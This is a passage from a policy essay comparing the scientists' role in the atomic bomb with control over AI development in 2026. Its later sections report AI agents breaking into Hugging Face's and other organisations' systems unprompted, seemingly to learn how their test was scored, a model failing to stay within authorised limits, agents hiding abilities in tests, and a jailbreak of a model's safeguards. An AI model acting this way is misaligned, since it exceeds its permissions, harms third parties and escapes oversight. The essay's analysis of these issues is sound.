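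Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck gave it to an assistant. Compton had attached a note saying that the committee had overlooked the lives the bomb might save and the warning its use would give the world about future wars. It isn't clear that Stimson ever read the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Army censors later inked over parts of every copy and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand".

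The four scientists on the panel sided with the Interim Committee. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They disclaimed any special competence in political or military problems, though two paragraphs earlier they had given political advice, recommending that Russia, France and China be told about the bomb before its use and asked for suggestions. According to OSTI, the committee confirmed its decision about Japan on 21 June but weakened the advice about allies, concluding that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviets at the coming Potsdam conference. There he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, but didn't say that it was atomic.

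Szilard tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. He and 69 others in Chicago asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms in detail and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. They accepted that the decision was his. The signers included the physicist Eugene Wigner, many junior chemists and research assistants, and two soldiers.

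The petition never reached Truman. Ord says it went through Byrnes, who opposed it, but Ord seems to have confused it with an earlier memorandum that Byrnes had refused to pass on that spring. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the petition from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who had insisted on official channels. Groves held it until August. Stimson was still in Europe, and his assistant marked it secret and filed it.

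At Oak Ridge, many scientists signed a petition about the use of the bomb before the Army stopped them, arguing that the petition revealed the bomb's existence. At Los Alamos, nobody circulated it. Teller later blamed Oppenheimer, who he said had told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. That may be true, but in early July Teller himself suggested that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and make peace more likely.

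Officials later listed the petition's signers, sorting them into "important" and "not important" and often noting when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with notes on its signers, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. Ord says that Groves had many signers fired. The departure dates alone are weak evidence of retaliation, since the project was shedding staff after the war ended, but many signers did not get clearances for later weapons work.

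### What the scientists won in 1946

Two days after Szilard's petition, the Interim Committee discussed a draft atomic energy law written by War Department lawyers. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) records that Conant worried about the draft's "sweeping powers" over research. In October, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a version of the draft in Congress. The May-Johnson bill provided for a part-time commission, a powerful administrator who could be a serving military officer, and long prison sentences for security breaches. May's committee at first held a single day of hearings on it.

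Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the May-Johnson bill. Many younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were furious. They formed a federation, rented an office in Washington and began lobbying senators and reporters. They found an ally in Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced a rival bill in December 1945. Truman dropped his support for May-Johnson, and on 1 August 1946 he signed a heavily amended version of McMahon's bill.

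The Atomic Energy Act put a commission of five full-time civilians in charge and made it the owner of all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissile material. The Act also created a category of information called restricted data, which covered almost everything about making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power. It was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the commission decided otherwise, and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could be executed.

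The scientists defeated the Army's bill and got a civilian monopoly with military advisers, but they had wanted more openness. In February 1946, while the Senate was working on the bill that replaced it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The senators tightened the secrecy rules and gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee. They also unknowingly broke a promise of full postwar collaboration with Britain, which Roosevelt and Churchill had recorded in a secret note.

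In October 1946, 109 academics met at Harvard and unanimously opposed an armed forces monopoly on atomic power, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Concur On Civil Control Of Atomic Power* (1946).

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The Act also gave scientists an official advisory role through the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. After the first Soviet test, the Commission asked the committee whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the October 1949 meeting said no. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never build such a weapon, which they feared could be used for genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted first to invite other countries to renounce it. Fermi said in testimony that Polenberg reprints that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born".

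The commissioners opposed the crash programme by three votes to two. But Lewis Strauss, one of the two in favour, pressed for it, as did the military chiefs, powerful members of Congress, Teller and Lawrence. Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence for a recommendation, and met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal explained his misgivings. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, then announced that the work would go on. He could reject the committee's advice because the Act made it only advisory. There were also reasons to disagree with the advice, since the Soviet Union might have built the weapon whatever the Americans did, and it tested a bomb that used fusion in 1953.

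In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. By then Strauss was its chairman and Nichols its general manager. The charges included Oppenheimer's friendships with Communists before the war, his lies to security officers in 1943 and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Army had known most of his early history when Groves cleared him, and had watched him ever since. John Lansdale, the wartime security chief, told the hearing that his men had opened Oppenheimer's mail and done "all sorts of nasty things". Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the post-war law.

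In 1954 a three-man board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, by four to one, on 29 June. Its majority cited his character and associations and said that his opinions on the hydrogen bomb weren't the reason, but many scientists didn't believe this. The only scientist on each body dissented: the chemist Ward Evans on the board and Henry Smyth on the Commission. The clearance had one day left to run, so the government could have let it lapse. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision and called the process flawed.

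### Did the scientists lose control?

The scientists who built the bomb are often said to have lost control of it, but they never had control. They came closest before there was a real programme. Lyman Briggs, who ran Roosevelt's uranium committee, received the British MAUD report in 1941 and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Lawrence what the British had found, and they pushed Washington to act. Ord calculates that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before the major commitment and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after it.

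Somebody else would probably have drawn attention to the MAUD report without Oliphant, but a delay of even a few months would have mattered because the bomb was ready only weeks before Japan surrendered. Szilard had a similarly large effect early on by drafting the letter to Roosevelt and persuading other physicists to withhold results that could have helped Germany. Ord admits that his list of influential people is subjective and favours those whose actions are easy to see. The list also includes Briggs and Bush, who held the programme back, and two spies, Klaus Fuchs and the British official John Cairncross, who gave the Soviets a summary of the report.

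Starting a programme was much easier than changing its purpose. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. By the time anyone knew that, the programme no longer needed his support. From 1942 the scientists' influence depended on officials who could choose which of them to listen to, and the scientists rarely agreed. In 1945 Stimson's committee could cite Oppenheimer's panel against Franck, and in 1950 Truman could ignore Oppenheimer and still have the support of Teller and Lawrence.

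Scientists were divided in 1946 as well, and some famous ones supported the Army's bill, so division can't fully explain their defeats. But the fight over the 1946 law was public, and the younger scientists could take their case to newspapers and senators. Szilard, who had lost in private in July 1945, testified against the May-Johnson bill before Congress three months later. Franck's committee, by contrast, had typed its report under a warning about the Espionage Act, and the advisers of 1949 wrote theirs in secret for a Commission that could not publish it without helping the Soviets. Publicity may have made the difference, but three or four episodes are too few to prove it.

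## Who controls AI progress, and does the comparison explain it?

The scientists who built the bomb could only advise a government that had started the project, paid for it and owned the results, whereas no government hired the people who built today's AI models. Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist, calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because of this difference. In a column of 8 October 2026, available in Mint as *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, she writes that the US government initiated and oversaw the whole bomb programme and then controlled nuclear technology at home, while private companies started, funded and carried out the search for AI without such oversight.

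Noonan is right about how the Manhattan Project and AI development began, but she overstates how well the government understood the bomb and understates how much it has done about AI. She says the government knew exactly what science it was dealing with, yet in 1941 Lyman Briggs failed to act on the British MAUD report. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models. Noonan warns that Altman will be in charge of the human future if things go on as they are. For that, he would need to set the direction of AI, control its inputs, be able to stop it and decide how people use it. He currently shares all of those powers with other people.

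### The board that fired Altman

A company's board formally decides who runs it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty to its mission of making AGI benefit humanity came before any duty to investors. On Friday 17 November they fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. In *Sam Altman*, the blogger digidai (2026) writes that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had texted Altman the night before to ask for a talk. When Altman joined the video call, the board was there without his ally Greg Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. The board's public statement said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, learned the news one minute before everyone else.

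The directors published no evidence at the time. Noonan quotes a New Yorker profile from April 2026, which reports that the directors believed Altman had deceived them about internal safety protocols. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi highlights the profile's account that Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to make the case against Altman, but was so afraid of him that he sent them as disappearing messages.

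Altman set up what he called a "government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides and signed their letter. Investors also wanted Altman back. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the investor Khosla blamed the firing on misplaced concern about existential risk, although the board had complained about Altman's honesty. After five days the board reinstated Altman, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left.

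OpenAI's directors had the legal right to choose who ran the company, but they couldn't make the staff stay or Microsoft keep paying. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi had similar leverage over Groves in 1943, when they threatened to stay away from Los Alamos. The government was in a much stronger position by 1954, when it withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance. Many scientists were angry, but the weapons laboratories carried on without him, and no rival employer could take their staff.

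In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors but held only about a quarter of the shares. Anthropic set up a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can elect most of its board. Such arrangements give outsiders a legal power much like the one OpenAI's directors had in 2023, and it would probably be just as hard to use against a popular chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board couldn't remove him even in theory.

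*Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Altman's firing in 2023 supports this argument. If he hadn't returned, most of OpenAI's researchers would have gone to Microsoft and done much the same work there. His character still matters for how OpenAI behaves, but replacing him wouldn't have stopped anybody from building frontier models.

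### Who pays, and who makes the chips

The historian Adam Tooze thinks AI differs from the bomb mainly in who pays for it and what they want. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, Tooze (2026) writes that the leading figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas those in the nuclear arms race were scientists, soldiers and officials. AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for it from their own large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. He thinks comparisons with Los Alamos make this look more dignified than it is.

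Tooze acknowledges that some people profited from nuclear weapons. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on the arms race between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and notes that much of it went to contractors who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed. But those contractors had to persuade the government to buy, while an AI company can raise money from investors and sell to the public. Anthropic's staff and shareholders also expect to make a great deal of money, whereas DuPont built Hanford for a fee of one dollar.

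Investors therefore have some of the power over inputs that Roosevelt had, but they don't always use it to demand speed. Anthropic went public in mid-November 2026, in the biggest initial offering in history according to *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. Two weeks later Amodei announced that he was delaying the company's next model, and the shares rose by more than 10 per cent that day. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that a short delay doesn't necessarily frighten them.

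Chips are harder to replace than money. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find most nuclear comparisons misleading but make an exception for chips. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a large AI model, and few countries can get either on an industrial scale.

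The resemblance has limits. The Soviet Union started out short of uranium ore, whereas China, America's main rival in AI, already has a large supply of computing power. Together, the two countries hold more than two-thirds of the total. Klyman and Piliero add that governments have no monopoly on chips, talent or knowledge. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Klyman and Piliero also complain that Nvidia has repeatedly got around American export rules, which shows how much the government depends on a company that loses sales when the rules work.

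At the end of November, Congress was considering three bills to tighten export rules. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, another would limit the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Lawmakers were negotiating to attach all three to a defence bill that has to pass before the end of the year. Amodei and OpenAI support the bills. They have security reasons, but the rules would also hold back their Chinese competitors.

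### Stopping without a president

Only Roosevelt or Truman could have cancelled the atomic bomb, whereas an AI company can stop its own work at any time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for limited periods. The last row of this table comes from The Business Times. The other rows come from the companies' announcements and from reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

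| Date in 2026 | Company | What it paused or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests; some riskier training, for several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
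| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The release of a new model; pretraining of the next one, by at least six weeks |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

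In each of these cases the company chose what to stop and when to start again. That is control over one company's work, which isn't the same as control over AI. La Nación explains the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950 while they were thinking about the nuclear race. Suppose two companies can each pause or continue, and score the results like this, with A's score first:

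| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Company B pauses, Company A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both paused.

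OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, so La Nación was already too cynical when it later concluded that the companies keep hinting at pauses but that none will risk its competitive position by making one. The scores in the table leave out the harm a company may do to itself. After its own agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI had a selfish reason to stop and fix the problem, whatever Anthropic did. But that kind of reason supports a short pause for repairs much more than it supports stopping for a year because of a danger to the whole world.

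The companies could agree to pause together, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. When a Vanity Fair interviewer asked Altman whether he would press a button that paused every company at once, he said the companies would need "things like antitrust exemptions" before they could discuss it. Noonan cites this answer as proof that he is a "lawyered-up billionaire", but Altman was right about the legal obstacle, which only the government can remove.

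### A letter that everyone read

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to build the technical tools for slowing down automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed. La Nación compares it with Leo Szilard's petition of July 1945, which Groves kept from Truman. The newspaper says that calls for restraint are corporate marketing in 2026, whereas during the war they were an internal betrayal that officials had to hide.

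That suspicion is unfair to the employees, many of whom own shares that could lose value if AI development slowed down. It is more reasonable when applied to the executives. Amodei followed the letter with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September, and Altman agreed with it within hours. Hassabis and Musk supported its general direction. On 30 November Amodei published a second part, which asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to have the power to block training or releases.

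Altman and Brockman published their own essay that day, arguing for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove its safeguards work before going past the next limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

Critics think the companies want rules that only they can afford. Tooze reports the suspicion that the companies' leaders were spreading alarm to protect a fragile monopoly, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also considers what the companies have to gain. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that a large company can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over one family of models, but a business making many small custom models can't.

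Congress could answer part of this objection by applying the rules only to frontier models, although small models that anyone can download and alter also pose dangers. Suspicion about the companies' motives would be harder to remove, because a sincere company and a cynical one might ask for the same law. Actions a company takes alone are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic delayed its next model without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. Such a delay is expensive, which makes it less likely to be only a lobbying tactic. Sacks, on the other side of the debate, made a similar point in September when he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, a remark quoted in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

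By early December the letter had changed the law little more than Szilard's petition had. Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Trump could read the 2026 letter if he wanted to, but he and his advisers had much the same reason to continue as officials in the early years of the war, who feared that a rival would get there first. Publicity seemed to help the scientists who fought the Army's atomic energy bill, but it hasn't been enough here. It may need longer, since about ten months passed between the introduction of that bill in October 1945 and the signing of the civilian one that replaced it. According to the Business Times, sweeping Democratic victories in November's midterm elections and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely.

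### Deciding who may use a model

The head of an AI company usually decides when to release a model and to whom. Gibbons compares this to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and points out that members of Congress have proposed limiting that authority, that most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch.

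Her comparison misses a problem that comes from having several companies. If one company's chief executive decides to hold a dangerous model back, another may still release a similar one. Suppose five companies each have such a model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or about 41 per cent. The real figure would be lower if they all relied on the same evidence and tended to make the same mistakes. Adding a second signature at one company would reduce the risk from that company only. A rule would have to cover all five.

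No company has stayed ahead long enough to decide for the others. Epoch AI found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay is almost as long as the average lead. Some of these changes may have been small, and the same few companies may have traded the lead, but none of them had anything like the four-year American monopoly on the bomb.

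Companies that publish their models' weights further weaken the leaders' control. Open-weight models run roughly four months behind the frontier. La Nación, citing the US government, puts the best Chinese models nine months behind. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates must rest on different tests. On either estimate, a company that withholds a dangerous model gives others months to prepare before someone else may release the weights of a similar one. Klyman and Piliero stress that nobody can then do much to stop it spreading. Users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply with a little extra training.

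On OpenRouter, a popular service that offers many companies' models, Chinese models handle more than 30 per cent of American businesses' processing, at prices up to 90 per cent lower. A strict rule for American AI companies alone could push more customers towards models it doesn't cover.

### June 2026, when the government stepped in

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Dario Altman*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic and OpenAI, points out that the order's text described it as voluntary and disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Ten days later Anthropic received a compulsory order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign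 staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

The Commerce Department issued the order, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The department's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that made Fable safe for the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found it.

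Anthropic objected that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them without any jailbreak. It said that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Aydoğan Ağlarcı, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government published nothing that would let anyone else judge how serious it was.

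On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a few trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and four days later he lifted the remaining controls. He addressed the first letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had reportedly replaced Amodei as its negotiator. Amodei was unpopular with the administration for his views on safety and his support for Kamala Harris in 2024. RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* reports that industry leaders didn't know who in Washington was making the decisions. The companies in the bomb programme at least knew who made the decisions, because they all dealt with Groves.

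OpenAI was in a similar position that month. At the White House's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to about twenty organisations, each of which the government had approved individually. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the government was choosing which organisations could use the two companies' restricted models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed. At the end of the month, the government was close to finishing a framework for reviewing new models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model or whether companies could really refuse.

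So the government controlled the use of some frontier models for part of the summer without owning them or passing a law. It could do this because companies that want government contracts, export licences and goodwill have good reasons to comply with its requests. This kind of control depends on who is in office and what they want. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because they can't see which requests a company received.

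Companies have also tried to limit the government's use of AI. DuPont never tried this with the plutonium it made at Hanford, which the Army owned and could use as the president wished. The Pentagon had to rely on Anthropic for Claude, and early in 2026 the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the administration moved to stop government agencies from using its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News, although the lawsuit was still going on in July.

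### What governments can do by law

Congress has passed no broad law on AI, so the main legal powers belong to other authorities.

| Authority | What it can do | Can it stop a company training a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Restrict foreigners' access to chips and models | Not directly, but it can bar foreign staff from using a model |
| European Commission | Inspect models, fine their makers and take models off the EU market | No |
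| California | Require safety plans and incident reports, and fine companies that fail to provide them | No |
| Signatories of the White House Accord | Carry out internal and external reviews, as they have promised | Only their own |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal agencies and recommend policy | No |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are stronger powers than any American state has, but an American company could respond by selling its newest model elsewhere.

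California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

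Federal policy relies more on promises. On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include Emil Michael of the Defense Department, which had spent much of the year fighting Anthropic.

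The name "Super Intelligence Force" suggests something like the Manhattan Engineer District, and Trump said he had modelled it on the Space Force. But Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out that it won't be an AI research laboratory. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it has 120 days, or until early February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to assess the risks and opportunities and advise on the government's role. It will also recommend how federal agencies can use their existing powers to respond better to hacks and other incidents. Its leaders are clear about the direction they want, since Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but they don't hire the researchers or pay for the chips.

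Some members of Congress want the government to have powers closer to those in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development until a federal agency had written rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for 20 years, and the government could dissolve their company. The sponsors copied these penalties from the law against developing nuclear weapons without permission.

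La Nación objects that nobody knows how to measure superintelligence, so a judge couldn't tell whether a system was superintelligent. Arms control worked by limiting things that inspectors could count, such as missiles and stocks of uranium. More than 300 monitoring stations around the world can pick up a nuclear test, whereas anyone can copy a model in minutes. This is a good argument against banning something undefined, but it is weaker against a limit on computing power, because large data centres are easy to find and chips can be counted. Even then, an agency would have to rely on the company that made a model for information about what it could do.

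### Whether the system keeps to its instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

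People can hold every legal power over an AI agent and still have it do something none of them chose. Bombs could also surprise their designers, as the Bravo test did in 1954, but that was a mistake about the physics, and the bomb couldn't pursue a goal or try to escape the test site.

The agents didn't take lasting control of anything. OpenAI moved to contain them and later paused some of its training. But the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A company can't use its power to stop a system until it knows that something is wrong.

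Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that the risk of losing control of AI was unacceptable. ifeng's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026) reports that a few weeks later he said the world should accept some "bad things", including hacking and fraud, in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The two statements are consistent if he meant hacking by people who misuse AI. The Hugging Face incident makes it harder to separate misuse from loss of control, because AI agents did the hacking.

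According to Noonan, opponents of regulation like to argue that people should be calmer about AI because some of the bomb's scientists wrongly feared it would set fire to the atmosphere. She answers that only a few scientists feared this, whereas all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that it may cause a physical disaster. "All" is an exaggeration, since Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has dismissed such fears for years.

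A better answer is that the physicists could settle the question by calculation before they tested anything, while nobody can do an equivalent calculation for an AI agent. Developers have to test the agent, and it may hide an ability during a test or gain one later when somebody connects it to a new tool. OpenAI's tests caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, but in July the agents escaped from a test.

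## Does the comparison show that a government will or should run AI development?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, predicted that the US government would be in charge of building the most advanced AI by about 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that makes this forecast, he stressed that he was mainly describing what would happen, whether people liked it or not. He also thinks it should happen, but that claim needs a separate argument.

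The Manhattan Project is more useful for predicting whether a government will run AI development than for deciding whether it should. It shows that a government can go from neglecting a technology to spending a noticeable share of GDP on it within about three years, once officials are convinced of its importance. It doesn't show that officials will be convinced about AI. And the fact that the Army ran the project doesn't mean that it should have, let alone that a general like Groves should run OpenAI.

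### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner based his forecast partly on the early weeks of Covid. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in power took the disease seriously, and within weeks Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expected AI to follow the same course. Models would keep improving, and a frightening demonstration would lead officials in Washington to start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project.

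| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Close: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Alarm in Washington around 2026 or 2027 | Partly: the government restricted two Anthropic models in June and set up the Super Intelligence Force in October |
| Leading companies merge, more or less voluntarily | No: they still compete, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November |
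| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028 | No sign of it |

His forecast has two years left, and he expected the change to come suddenly, so its absence in 2026 doesn't prove him wrong. But the Hugging Face break-in was roughly the kind of shock he had in mind, and the main federal response was a new body with 120 days to make recommendations. A break-in that caused deaths or a long blackout might have produced a stronger one.

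Part of the forecast is also so broad that it would be hard to get wrong. He wrote that the government would become involved "in one form or another", perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. In June 2026 officials decided which customers could use certain models. That is a form of involvement, but OpenAI and Anthropic still chose what to build.

The US president may already have some of the legal powers he would need to centralise AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If he used it to direct enough computing power to a government project, nobody else could train a frontier model, and he wouldn't have to nationalise any company. Experts disagree about whether he could do this without Congress or the courts.

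Aschenbrenner was campaigning for the policy he forecast, so it is hard to know how much of his confidence comes from evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that he meant his essay to be the AI era's "Long Telegram", the 1946 dispatch in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert Washington to the Soviet threat. Szilard's 1939 letter to Roosevelt was also a warning meant to produce a government programme.

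### What the Genesis Mission does

The US government already has an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, that it compares to the Manhattan Project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. These details come from *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu that cites the department and the White House.

The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. On 22 July 2026 the department picked its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The projects' subjects include fusion, new materials, quantum computing and particle physics. Each team gets access to AI models, software for running AI agents, and the national laboratories' supercomputers.

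The most ambitious project, Prometheus, will receive $60 million over three years. Idaho National Laboratory and its partners want to use AI to help design, build and operate a nuclear reactor. They aim to work at least twice as fast as usual and cut operating costs by more than half. Only Prometheus went straight to the second phase of funding, which the other projects have to compete for. The director of Oak Ridge expects only about one in ten of them to succeed. Some scientists worry that the nine-month first phase is too short for basic research.

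The government is paying scientists to use AI, and nothing in this description involves building a frontier model. Huxiu's article says explicitly that the mission isn't about training a larger chatbot. Technology companies provide much of what the scientists need. Microsoft, for example, has promised $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits. Federal commitments to the whole mission total a little over $5 billion, about a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 alone. This arrangement is closer to the wartime research contracts that Vannevar Bush's office gave to universities than to anything Groves ran.

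### What the advocates want

The best-known official proposal is the first of 32 recommendations in the *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

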